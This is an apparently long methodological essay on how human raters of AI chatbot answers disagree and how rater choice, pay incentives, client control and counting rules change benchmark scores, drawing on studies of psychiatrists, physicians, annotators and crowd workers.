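*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) supports the finding on suicide but not the one on self-harm. Six clinicians read simulated conversations and rated, among other things, how severe the user's risk was. Of the four risks, agreement was lowest for suicide, where pairs of clinicians gave the same rating 65.7% of the time, and highest for self-harm, at 83.9%. These ratings measured the user's risk rather than the quality of the chatbot's answer, so the two studies are only loosely comparable.

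### Three outlooks, with one person for each

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Rater A first considered whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed safe answers even if they helped little. Rater B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make someone close the chat and not try again. Rater C emphasised culture, because an answer that suits one community might be completely wrong for another.

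The raters differed most over boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer shows the limits of the chatbot's role. Rater C gave high scores only to answers that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater C explained that a chatbot can't know how isolated users are or whom they could consult, and that both affect the risk. Rater A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

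Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies. That is plausible for boundaries, where A and C gave clear and opposed reasons. But with only one person per outlook, the study can't separate the effect of an outlook from the effects of that person's other traits. Rater A is a child and adolescent psychiatrist with four years' experience, Rater B treats adults and has thirteen years' experience, and either could be stricter or more lenient by temperament. The researchers would need several psychiatrists with each outlook to see whether those who share one also score alike. They fairly describe their result as an "existence proof" that needs replication.

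The interviews also came after the ratings, and experts can't always explain their own scoring accurately. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model reproduce the scores that nine technology experts had given to business proposals. When they added an expert's description of their criteria, the model became less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. The model or the training method may have caused the drop, and business proposals raise few moral questions. Still, the result is a reason to check experts' stated standards against their scores.

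Some of the psychiatrists' disagreement may also be noise. Each psychiatrist rated each answer once, so nobody knows how often they would have given the same score again. When Lin and colleagues asked experts to rescore some proposals after about three months, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest differed by one point. They don't report how many scores they compared, and 37.5% could be as few as three of eight.

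### Which psychiatrist saw the most harm?

Jafari and colleagues use the harm scores to support their account of Rater C. They write that higher scores on these two factors mean more potential harm, and that C, who scored highest, therefore saw the answers as both more harmful and less helpful than the others did. In the rubric in their appendix, however, higher scores mean less harm. A 5 for severity means "No foreseeable harm", and a 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely.

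The psychiatrists almost certainly followed the rubric, because the rating screen showed its descriptions beside every answer. If C had used the scale in reverse, an average of 4.73 would mean that C thought most of the answers could lead to someone's death. So C saw the least harm and B the most.

C therefore seems to have found the answers safe but cold and lacking in disclaimers. This view is also coherent, but the paper describes a different one. The difference shows how easily people can fit a story about someone's philosophy to a set of averages.

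### Strictness, wording and principle

For boundaries, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as structured disagreement, worse than chance, in which one rater scored high when others scored low. But alpha can also fall below zero when raters rank the answers identically and differ only in strictness. For example, if one psychiatrist scores four answers 3, 4, 4 and 5, and another scores them 1, 2, 2 and 3, alpha calculated from squared differences is −0.17.

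Something similar probably happened here. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, or 92%. The paper points out that C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, but C gave nearly everything a 2, so A's score made little difference to C's.

On average, the three boundary ratings lay about 0.77 points from their mean. If the psychiatrists had differed only by the constant gaps between their averages, the figure would have been 0.69. This also suggests that they disagreed mainly about how high to set the standard, and much less about which answers came closer to it.

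Researchers can remove such gaps by subtracting each rater's average before comparing ratings, as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) did with clinicians' safety ratings of 375 chatbot replies. For boundaries, though, this would also remove C's main point, that hardly any of the answers were good enough.

The rubric made the split worse by combining two questions. A score of 2 for boundaries means "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 means the answer states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. Many answers presumably recommended a doctor, made no diagnosis and included no disclaimer, so they fitted neither description. C seems to have based its scores on the missing disclaimer, and A on the recommendation.

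A team could separate disagreement caused by ambiguity from disagreement over principle by asking three questions. Does the answer say that it comes from an AI? Does it recommend professional help? Should an answer like this one always say that it comes from an AI? A and C would probably agree on the first two, since they can check the text, and differ on the third.

Even the third question is partly factual. Reminders might lead people to seek proper care, or they might drive away people who have nobody else to talk to. A trial could measure how often each happens. If A and C still disagreed after seeing the results, they would be weighing the two outcomes differently, and more clinical knowledge would be unlikely to settle that.

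### Clinicians who agree because the form decides

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would have helped their psychiatrists agree, but clinicians did agree on a similar task in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026). Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, some with users at risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, using a form with 30 specific items, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77.

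Their rubric specifies an answer to the question that divided A and C. A chatbot that fails to remind users that it is an AI is rated "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm". Clinicians should choose that rating whether they consider such reminders essential or pointless. As in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, their agreement doesn't show that they accept the rule.

Other differences between the studies probably mattered too. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which developed the benchmark, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that shared policies and culture may have raised agreement. The clinicians also received feedback after every 30 conversations. The chatbots' behaviour varied more than in the psychiatrists' study, with 31% of the ratings "Best Practice" and 24% "High Potential for Harm".

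Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) report in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* that, in an earlier trial at the same company, 15 clinicians using an older version of the rubric rated chatbot safety inconsistently. The researchers therefore planned more structured training. The company then changed the rubric, the training and the conversations, so the later improvement can't be credited to any one of these changes.

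When clinicians disagreed in the later study, the most common split was between the best and worst ratings, "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm" (27.5% of disagreements). The scoring rule helps explain this, because one serious fault is enough for the worst rating. If one clinician notices a missing crisis number and another doesn't, their ratings can be at opposite ends of the scale.

Specific questions seem to help raters agree in other studies too, but the figures need careful interpretation. In K-Bench, clinicians agreed on 98.2% of items about clinical judgement. The models that Vowels and colleagues tested averaged 99.8 out of 100 on that part, so clinicians who passed everything would probably have agreed almost as often. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 supportive replies. Kappa was 0.80 for whether a reply soothed the user and 0.40 for whether it endorsed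 the user's view, although with so few replies the second figure could plausibly be from 0.04 to 0.64.

### Physicians disagree most when information is missing

A panel of three psychiatrists or six clinicians is too small to represent a profession. HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of AI answers to health questions, used a much larger panel. Physicians judged whether answers met particular criteria, such as referring an emergency to urgent care. HealthBench reports agreement of 55% to 75% between physicians, and about the same between physicians and the model that grades the answers.

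Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Physicians judging the same answer by the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Much of their agreement in the other cases could be chance, because they marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.36.

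Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to physicians' reactions to particular cases and to inconsistency. But their model has no separate term for the case, so this remainder must also include real differences in answer quality that both physicians recognised.

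The 2.4% doesn't rule out different schools of thought either, because a physician who is strict about referrals and lenient about hedging can still have an ordinary average.

The most useful finding concerns uncertainty. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled 711 of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Prompt | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
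| Medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Unsettled medical evidence apparently didn't make the physicians disagree, plausibly because they agreed on what a good answer should do in such cases, such as admit the uncertainty. But when a prompt leaves out a patient's age or symptoms, each physician has to imagine them, and they may imagine different patients. Rater B in the psychiatrists' study described the same problem: "I might imagine a different person than you do."

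More expertise wouldn't fix this disagreement. Better prompts might help, but probably not much, since the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most cases also had just two physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas can't tell lasting differences of opinion from passing ones, because no physician judged the same case twice. They cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at a borderline type of breast biopsy repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

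### What local people saw in the photographs

People can gain expertise outside a profession. Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, studied 1,851 tweets with images, collected from young people connected to a Chicago gang member's Twitter network. Two Black Chicagoans (a community member and an outreach worker for a violence prevention group) labelled each tweet for aggression, loss and substance use. So did two social work students, who had trained by studying the area's history, observing users' profiles and practising on 100 tweets.

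The local experts noticed things that the students could not. One recognised a handmade card as the kind people send from prison, and labelled the tweet as loss. Both recognised drawings of local rappers who had been killed. They also knew that "throwing up" a gang's hand sign shows allegiance, while "throwing down" the sign shows disrespect.

The two groups agreed well on loss and substance use, but not on aggression:

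| Labels for aggression | Students | Local experts |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets labelled aggressive | 2.9% and 4.8% | 13.4% and 20.3% |
| Tweets on which the pair disagreed | 5.7% | 13.4% |
| Correlation between the pair | 0.23 | 0.54 |

The students disagreed with each other less than half as often as the local experts did, mainly because they rarely called anything aggressive. A team that chose raters by raw agreement would therefore pick the students. Adding more students probably wouldn't help, because a hand gesture in the picture didn't make them significantly more likely to choose "aggression".

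The local experts also disagreed with each other more often when a picture contained a hand gesture. Their knowledge corrected an error the students shared and revealed a question on which informed people differ.

Differences in stakeholder position or values, as well as in knowledge, could explain the gap. Patton and colleagues suggest that the local experts may label more tweets as aggressive to keep their community safe, since a missed threat could lead to the death of someone they know. The students may have avoided the label because they didn't want to reinforce stereotypes about Black teenagers. The researchers could have tested whether knowledge explained the gap by explaining the hand signs to the students and asking them to label the tweets again.

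In interviews, the local experts admitted that they too had sometimes picked the wrong label by accident, perhaps because they worked quickly. Patton and colleagues had only two people in each group, so the figures can't show how Chicagoans or social work students in general would label the tweets.

### When to defer to experts

A team should defer to experts when the experts know a fact that other raters don't and the team can check it. Someone who recognises a prison card is right about the card, no matter how many crowd workers see an ordinary drawing. A psychiatrist who knows that a suggested dose is lethal should overrule a majority who think the answer looks helpful. In these cases, the team should correct the label rather than record a difference of opinion.

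When qualified people disagree on principle, as A and C do about disclaimers, the team can't defer to "the experts" without choosing which ones. It can adopt one side's rule and say so, or publish results under both. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their clinical outlook before they start, so the team can report ratings by outlook. This is sensible if the team also checks whether people who declare the same outlook give similar scores.

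Lived experience often combines knowledge with a personal stake, so it needs more careful handling. A man who once recovered from a suicidal crisis may know which phrases make people stop talking, and he may also care more than a clinician does about not being treated as a danger to himself. The team can teach the other raters what he knows, as Patton and colleagues did when they used local experts' insights to train the students, but it can't pass on his stake in the same way, so people like him need to rate the answers themselves. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that their panel left out patients, carers and peer support workers. Power partly determines who counts as an expert, as interviews with annotators show more directly.

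For the care-home reply, the team could therefore defer to a dementia nurse about how residents react to such a lie, but not about whether a daughter may break her promise.

### How many experts, and why not to average them

The number of experts depends on what the team wants to know. If it wants a stable average, it can estimate the reliability of the average of k raters from the reliability ρ of one:

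reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For boundaries, where ρ was 0.087, the average rating from three psychiatrists has a reliability of 0.22. Reaching 0.75, which usually counts as excellent, would take 32 psychiatrists. For all the factors pooled, with ρ at 0.269, it would take nine. If the team only wants to compare models and the same people rate every answer, it needs fewer raters, because each rater's strictness affects all the models equally.

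A stable average can still fail to reflect any rater's judgment. When A gives an answer a 4 for boundaries and C gives it a 2, the mean is 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer in an answer that is still slightly too directive. Neither psychiatrist judged the answer that way. If a panel of 32 split evenly between 4s and 2s, the team would be more confident in the mean of 3, even though no rater had chosen that score.

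A majority vote doesn't produce an invented middle position, but the result depends on who is on the panel. Disclaimers are optional if the panel has two people like A and one like C, but nearly every answer fails if it has two like C.

Three experts are too few if the team wants to know which outlooks exist. Suppose one in five psychiatrists shares C's view of disclaimers. A random panel of three would include nobody who does 51% of the time. The team would need 14 psychiatrists for a 95% chance of including at least one. It needs at least two to tell a shared outlook from a personal habit, and that would take 22 psychiatrists for the same chance.

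Few teams can afford to have 22 psychiatrists rate every answer. They could have a larger and more varied group rate a small sample of answers to find the questions on which experts differ in principle. A few experts could then rate the rest, answering each of those questions separately. The team could report that, say, 95% of answers contained no dangerous advice and 8% included a disclaimer, and let readers decide how much the disclaimer matters.

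## Interviews and fieldwork with annotation workers

Ratings alone don't show whether raters gave their own views or the answers they thought the client wanted, so researchers have to watch annotators at work and talk to them. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on several weeks of fieldwork at two companies that label images for clients, and on 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers, some of them at other firms.

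The company in Buenos Aires employed about 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid them the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. The company in Sofia relied on about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East. It paid them by the picture and sometimes by the annotation.

### Whose reading became the label

One project in Sofia was for a client building face recognition for mobile phones. In an email, the client told annotators to label each face by sex, age band and ethnicity, and listed seven ethnicities, including "Caucasian", "Korean" and "Latino". The annotator who managed the project said nobody had asked him a question about it. When the interviewer doubted that anyone could tell from a photo whether a person was over 65, he zoomed in on the face and replied, "Everything is clear!" The company's founder said that if annotators were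 unsure, they would ask the client, and that "we usually obey everything that they say".

A reviewer in Buenos Aires said that annotators brought their questions to her, she asked the team leader, the leader asked the quality analysts, and the analysts asked the client, who had the final say. On an earlier project, she had felt entirely sure of her interpretation until the client told the team that it was all wrong, and she concluded that she had been mistaken.

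In another Buenos Aires project, the client unusually left the categories open. The team had to count and classify the vehicles in a video of a petrol station. The client had given the same job to several companies and planned to hire the best one. Annotators wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. A quality analyst said that the team tried to guess what the client would value most. To save time, each annotator counted only one kind of vehicle, and the analyst said that the client wouldn't pay for a second count. Since nobody counted the same vehicles twice, errors couldn't show up as disagreement between annotators.

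These cases are good evidence that clients controlled the labels, but weaker evidence that annotators privately disagreed, because most found the labels self-evident. Miceli and colleagues explain this with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea that people come to see classifications imposed by the powerful as natural. That may be right, but some annotators may simply have agreed with the labels, and others may not have wanted to criticise a client in front of a stranger. In Sofia, the company proposed the interviewees, some had limited English, and colleagues translated for two of them.

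The researchers also chose companies with clear hierarchies and vulnerable workers, partly because they expected tensions over power to be more visible there. The study therefore can't show how common such control is. Several workers said that clear instructions made their work easier, and the petrol-station team felt overwhelmed without them, so workers did not experience the control only as a constraint.

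### From the client's categories to higher agreement

Control over the task could raise agreement in five steps. Fieldwork supports the first steps better than the last.

| Step | What the fieldwork shows |
|---|---|
| The client sets the categories | Observed directly, with the petrol-station project as an exception |
| Pay or further work depends on matching the expected answer | Observed for companies competing for a contract, but not for individual annotators who dissent |
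| Workers guess the expected answer | A quality analyst described her team doing this |
| Workers stop reporting other views | Inferred from their deference to clients |
| Agreement rises | Inferred, since the researchers didn't measure agreement |

*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that one team of AI researchers used a "super group" of annotators who had shown high agreement with experts. Crowd-work platforms also let clients screen workers by approval rate, the share of their past work that clients accepted. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) recruited raters this way on Prolific for *Label from Somewhere*. A worker whose answers a client rejects can therefore lose future jobs as well as the fee for the rejected work.

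A worker might then hide a sincere view to earn more. Suppose a rater thinks the care-home reply is harmful and will get a 10-cent bonus if her answer matches another randomly chosen rater's. If she expects 70% of the others to choose "fine", she can expect to earn 3 cents on average by answering honestly and 7 by choosing "fine". If everyone in her position reasons this way, all the raters choose "fine", and the chance that two of them agree rises from 58% (0.7² + 0.3²) to 100%.

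But paying for agreement doesn't always discourage honesty. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) analyses a scheme that rewards reviewers of scientific papers for matching one another. Suppose a paper can score from 0 to 4 and a reviewer starts with no idea which score it deserves. If she reads it and thinks it deserves a 4, she should put the chance that another reviewer thinks the same at 2/6, and the chance of each of the other scores at 1/6. Her own opinion is then her best guess of what another reviewer will say, so reporting it honestly gives her the best chance of a reward.

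The argument fails when a rater already knows that most people disagree with her. Paying raters for agreement therefore puts the most pressure on those who know they hold a minority view, such as the only rater over seventy in a young pool. Their dissent is often the most important to record in a benchmark.

### Experiments that pay people to agree

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment that Gao and colleagues ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2014. Each participant received one of two signals and reported which one they had seen, so the researchers could tell who was honest. One group's pay depended on how their reports compared with other people's, while a control group got a fixed amount. Over many rounds, the first group learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better. The control group was more truthful.

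This supports the middle of the chain, but the evidence comes from a game in which honesty had little meaning. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016), apparently discussing the same experiment, notes that the task took little effort and that nobody had encouraged participants to be truthful. The researchers also showed participants what each combination of reports would earn. An annotator who feels strongly about lying to a confused parent might give up a few cents to report their real opinion.

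Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016), in *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, used a task closer to real annotation, asking 1,135 workers to name the main emotion in each of ten tweets for 50 cents and a possible 10-cent bonus. They randomly assigned each worker one of six descriptions of how to earn the bonus. On easy tweets, the description made no significant difference to agreement. On difficult ones, such as sarcastic tweets, workers agreed least when the bonus was for showing "additional effort" and significantly more when it was for answers that "are approved by our professors", which resembles a client's approval. The most effective description asked for answers that agreed with other workers' and were "novel".

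It is less clear that a bonus simply for agreeing with other workers was effective, since Madjiheurem and colleagues don't report that it worked significantly better than the appeal to effort. Some of the other differences were only just significant, and with 15 possible comparisons between pairs of the six descriptions, a few of these could also be due to chance.

The experiment also can't show whether workers who hoped for the professors' approval guessed what professors would say or read the tweets more closely. The researchers measured correctness against the workers' own most popular labels, so a widely shared guess would count as correct.

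Neither experiment dealt with harm. A better test would randomly assign raters of chatbot replies to receive either flat pay or pay for matching the client's answer. It would then compare their answers with opinions they gave privately, which could not affect their pay.

### What 346 papers say about compliance

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) presents this pattern as well established. It reviews 346 papers on how people produce and combine labels, selected from 30,897 papers from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. It describes "performative alignment", in which workers in the Global South fear losing their pay, suppress their own cultural views and guess "what the requester wants".

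The evidence for that claim comes from far fewer than 346 papers. The review cites three for it, all from 2022, and two of them share authors with the review. The overlap is no reason to distrust those two papers, but they don't provide an independent check. The review lists only 22 papers under its theme of labour conditions. One of these is about women who drive or deliver for gig platforms, which the reviewers present as a comparison with annotation.

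The geographic focus of the research also fits the claim poorly. About 73% of the 346 studies focus on the Global North, and 10% focus on the Global South alone. Munir and colleagues themselves criticise this imbalance.

The review does not describe any scoring of study quality, so readers can't tell how much weight it gave a small set of interviews compared with a controlled experiment. Some of its citations also look doubtful. One of the three references for the claim that volunteers are often more accurate than paid workers is a paper whose title is about model uncertainty in algorithmic discrimination.

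The review is a useful guide to scattered research, and its account of compliance fits what the quality analyst in Buenos Aires said. But the review doesn't show how many workers hide their views, how often, or how much this changes the labels.

### When people only check a machine's suggestions

Munir and colleagues also warn that annotators increasingly check labels that a model has proposed instead of choosing their own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) gives this concern stronger support with a controlled experiment. In it, 410 crowd workers labelled the themes in quotes from community conversations, many of them about covid-19 vaccination in New York. Some workers saw labels suggested by a language model, and others saw no suggestions. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

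A majority of workers chose 40% of GPT-4's proposed labels when they couldn't see the suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they could, depending on how the form presented them. The share chosen by all five workers rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the form had already highlighted the proposed labels. The suggestions didn't make workers faster. Workers failed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the change.

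The suggestions also made the model look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model adds wrong labels or misses right ones. The same GPT-4 output averaged 0.47 against the majority labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions.

The same could happen with a benchmark of harm. If an LLM judge first marks the care-home reply "fine" and people only confirm or correct that mark, their labels will probably make the judge look more accurate than it is.

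The suggestions changed these workers' answers without any threat to their pay. Anchoring may explain this, meaning that the first plausible answer workers saw pulled their judgement towards it. Workers may also have assumed that the researchers expected them to accept the suggestions, or have found some suggestions better than their own ideas. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Specialists might also be harder to sway than crowd workers.

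### Asking raters where they judge from

To give raters more room to explain themselves, Arzberger and colleagues asked 30 Prolific workers in *Label from Somewhere* to state the social position from which they judged. The workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. Finally, they highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged them with the parts of their identity that had shaped their view, and gave a short reason. Five workers later took part in hour-long interviews.

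The relevant part of a person's identity changed with the text. One Black woman tagged gender when she objected to the job advertisement's mention of a male-dominated executive team, and ethnicity when she objected to the beauty advertisement. A dataset that recorded only her demographics would not show which one mattered for each text.

The tags could mislead too. Another woman wrote that people on low incomes might feel excluded by luxury products, but she tagged only gender. Someone who analysed the tags without reading her reason would miss her point about class.

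Reflection also seems to have changed some judgements. The same woman had called the job advertisement "very fair" but later noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual people. Arzberger and colleagues report that other workers' ratings also diverged from their later reflections, but they don't say how many workers this applied to. The study had no control group, so reading the texts a second time might have had the same effect. Workers who had just described how gender affected their lives were also more likely to look for gender in the texts, which the researchers had deliberately filled with cues about fairness.

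The method was emotionally difficult for some workers. One man became emotional when he recalled his childhood experiences of assimilation. A White woman felt guilty about her advantages, and another felt uncomfortable until she was reassured that Prolific would not share her data. Some workers wrote very little, such as the single word "Women". The researchers interpret this as a choice to hold back, though workers who were rushing could have given the same answers.

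Privacy is a particular problem because a few personal details can identify someone even without a name. A dataset might not need to say that a rater is a 74-year-old Bulgarian nurse whose husband has dementia. For the care-home reply, researchers could often just ask whether the rater has cared for someone with dementia, let them skip the question, and publish only group totals.

Asking raters about their position can reveal reasons that don't show up in their votes, but it doesn't give them any power over the task. A rater who explains why she objects to a category still has to use it if the client won't change it. She may also hesitate to be frank with someone who can reject her work.

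### When a client should overrule raters

Clients sometimes have good reason to control annotators' answers. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for people whose ratings train language models. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about facts or public opinion, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. The distinction applies equally well to benchmarks.

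If the raters' job is to apply the designers' judgement to more cases, the designers can legitimately overrule them. A company that publishes a rule against helping users deceive people with dementia needs every rater to apply it the same way, including raters who think such lies are kind. It can reasonably test raters against its own labels.

A shared rule might also protect people from majority opinion. If eight of ten raters see nothing wrong with a joke about a small religious minority, a majority vote will pass it. A rule against demeaning people for their religion could lead the same ten raters to reject it. This argument is reasonable, but whether a rule protects targets of abuse in practice depends on what it covers and who wrote it. In DIVE, for instance, raters trained in safety policy missed many cases of bias that a more diverse pool flagged.

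Written rules can also protect workers. Raters who followed a published instruction have grounds to contest a rejection, which they would lack if they had to guess what the client wanted.

The case for control is much weaker when a benchmark is supposed to show what people think. Coyne points out that raters who represent a population need not agree with one another, so their work shouldn't be judged by how much they agree. If they are also meant to have authority, they should be a random or representative sample, and the organisation must accept decisions it dislikes. If a team asks for personal opinions, rejects raters whose answers differ from its own labels and then presents the result as public opinion, it is using its control to misreport what it measured.

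### What a benchmark should disclose

Readers can judge whether control was appropriate only if they know how the team used it. Miceli and colleagues want documentation to record whose product the labels serve, whose reasoning shaped the categories, who resolved discrepancies and who decided whether labels were correct. For a value-laden benchmark, the team should add details about pay, rejected work, instructions and objections.

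Reports on pay should include the rate, the typical time a task took and whether any payment depended on the answers. Arzberger and colleagues report paying £9 an hour for a task that took 32 minutes on average. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), workers named an average minimum of $13.72 an hour. Most said a bonus would make them try harder, but some doubted that clients would pay it. Hourly figures should also count the unpaid time workers spend looking for tasks.

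Rules for rejecting work can change the labels. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed highly inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority's verdict on harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts and average ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. That doesn't show which version is better, since inconsistent people may be careless or sincerely torn. The team should state the rule, how many people it excluded and whether they were paid. It should also say whether any check compared their opinions with an expected answer.

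Anyone who publishes an evaluation should include the full instructions to raters, along with the form, the examples, the answers to raters' questions and any suggestions from a model. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) reproduces the text shown to raters, including a warning that the researchers "will be carefully monitoring each submission". Readers can then consider whether the warning made raters more careful or more cautious. Some clients will resist this openness. In Sofia, the client of a project on damaged cars treated its labels as a strategic advantage and asked Miceli and colleagues not to describe them. A company may keep a private product test secret, but it has a weaker case for secrecy if it wants others to trust its benchmark.

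Finally, the team should explain how raters could skip an item, challenge a category or appeal against a rejection. Munir and colleagues recommend a right to refuse work without receiving lower ratings or fewer future jobs. Publishing how often raters used these options and what happened next would also help. For the care-home reply, the team might report that it wrote the rule "count deception as harm" itself, that it paid everyone who passed an attention check, and that 12 of 100 raters objected to the rule. If nobody had objected, readers would still need to know whether raters could have done so easily and safely.

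## How the choice of raters and counting rule changes benchmark scores

A team that publishes its instructions, pay rates and every objection still has to turn the ratings into a score, and the same ratings can produce different winners depending on how the team counts them.

Suppose a benchmark compares two chatbots, X and Y, on questions about family dilemmas like the care-home one. Raters from two groups, A and B, mark each answer as acceptable or not. Group A accepts 70% of X's answers and 55% of Y's. Group B accepts 30% of X's answers and 60% of Y's. If a is the share of raters who belong to group A, the average acceptance rates are

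X: 0.70a + 0.30(1 − a)

Y: 0.55a + 0.60(1 − a)

X leads Y when group A makes up more than two thirds of the rater pool, and trails when it makes up less. X wins by 62% to 56% when 80% of the pool is from group A, but loses by 57% to 54% when only 60% is, although no rater has changed their mind about any answer.

The counting rule also affects the score. Instead of the mean, the team could use a majority vote or the score from whichever group rates the model lowest. The result of a majority vote depends on how much the members of each group agree, so the table assumes the extreme case, in which they always agree and everyone rates every answer.

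| Share of raters from group A | Mean | Majority vote | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | X leads, 62–56 | X leads, 70–55 | Y leads, 55–30 |
| 60% | Y leads, 57–54 | X leads, 70–55 | Y leads, 55–30 |
| 40% | Y leads, 58–46 | Y leads, 60–30 | Y leads, 55–30 |

Even the number of raters per answer can change the winner of a majority vote. When each answer goes to a random panel from the pool with 60% from group A, Y leads by 56.8% to 55.9% with panels of three, but X leads by 57.3% to 56.6% with panels of five. The lead changes because a larger panel is more likely to have a majority from group A.

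DIVE showed that real groups are much less uniform. A majority vote can then hide a difference between models instead of exaggerating it. If 54% of the pool accepted each of X's answers and 57% accepted each of Y's, a majority vote of the whole pool would accept every answer, so both models would score 100%.

Of the three rules, the mean estimates how often a randomly chosen rater will accept an answer, a majority vote counts the answers that most people would accept, and the third rule shows whether a model serves some group badly. The third rule is unreliable when groups are small. If ten groups all truly accept 60% of a model's answers, and each group's measured score has a standard error of 10 points, the lowest measured score will average about 45%.

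The mix of raters can reverse a ranking based on the mean only if the groups prefer different models. Group A prefers X by 15 points and group B prefers Y by 30, so which model leads overall depends on each group's share of the raters. A difference in strictness between the groups doesn't affect the ranking if the stricter group accepts fewer answers from both models by the same amount.

### Two raters, three failure rates

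A team with only two raters still has to choose a counting rule. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) studied chatbots that comfort people who asked for practical help, or give advice to people who only wanted comfort. They wrote 230 requests and collected 4,134 answers from 18 models. The two researchers each scored every answer from 0 to 3 for how far the wrong kind of content had displaced what the user wanted, and a score of 2 or more counted as a failure.

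The failure rate was 7.2% when both raters had to score an answer as a failure, 7.8% when their average score had to reach 2, and 15.5% when one rater was enough. The first two rates are close because a 2 and a 1 average only 1.5, which is below the threshold.

The two raters agreed about 92% of the time on whether an answer had failed. But failures were rare, so the raters disagreed on more answers (8%) than they both considered failures (7%).

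Ariel and Laban conclude that the choice of rule changes the rates but not the ranking. This is true of the broad picture. The same nine models had the lowest failure rates under all three rules, Llama 3 8B always came last, and the correlations between the rankings were 0.91 to 0.99. Among the weaker models, however, the order changed:

| Model | Both raters | Average of 2 or more | Either rater |
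|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.8% | 11.8% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 6.5% | 7.4% | 21.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.9% | 12.2% | 30.0% |

GPT-4o did worst of these three models when an answer counted as a failure only if both raters agreed, and best when one rater was enough. The raters disagreed on far more of the Qwen models' answers, so the one-rater rule hurt those models more. When scores depend on a cut-off, a difference in strictness between raters can therefore change how models rank, even though it would cancel out if we compared mean ratings.

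The best rule depends on the use. A developer looking for possible problems may want to see every answer that worried either rater, while someone who publicly accuses a company of harm should probably require both raters to flag an answer. The "either" rule also gets stricter as a team adds raters. If each rater independently flags 5% of perfectly good answers by mistake, two raters will flag almost 10% of them and five will flag 23%. Under this rule, failure rates from benchmarks with different numbers of raters are therefore not comparable.

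Changing the raters had less effect than changing the counting rule. When two outside raters scored a sample of the answers, the failure rate for the strongest group of models on the practical requests rose from 4.2% to 8.3%. Those percentages are consistent with an increase from one failure to two among 24 answers.

### Counting each person's stable view

Both the majority vote and the mean treat every answer as the rater's real opinion, including slips. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to remove the slips while keeping the real disagreement. They worked on classifiers that sort comments into categories such as toxic and harmless, but the method would suit any benchmark with several ratings per item.

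They define a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they rated the same item many times. They first estimate how often a rating differs from the rater's primary label, using questions that the same person answered more than once. If a dataset has no repeated questions, they approximate this rate from patterns in the whole table of ratings. They then use this rate to estimate how many people hold each primary label for each item. Finally, they compare the classifier's decision with every person's primary label, not with one gold label.

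A simplified version for a yes/no question shows the effect. Let t be the share of people whose primary label is "toxic", and p the chance that a rating is a flip. The share of "toxic" ratings that the team sees is

s = t(1 − p) + (1 − t)p

so t = (s − p) / (1 − 2p).

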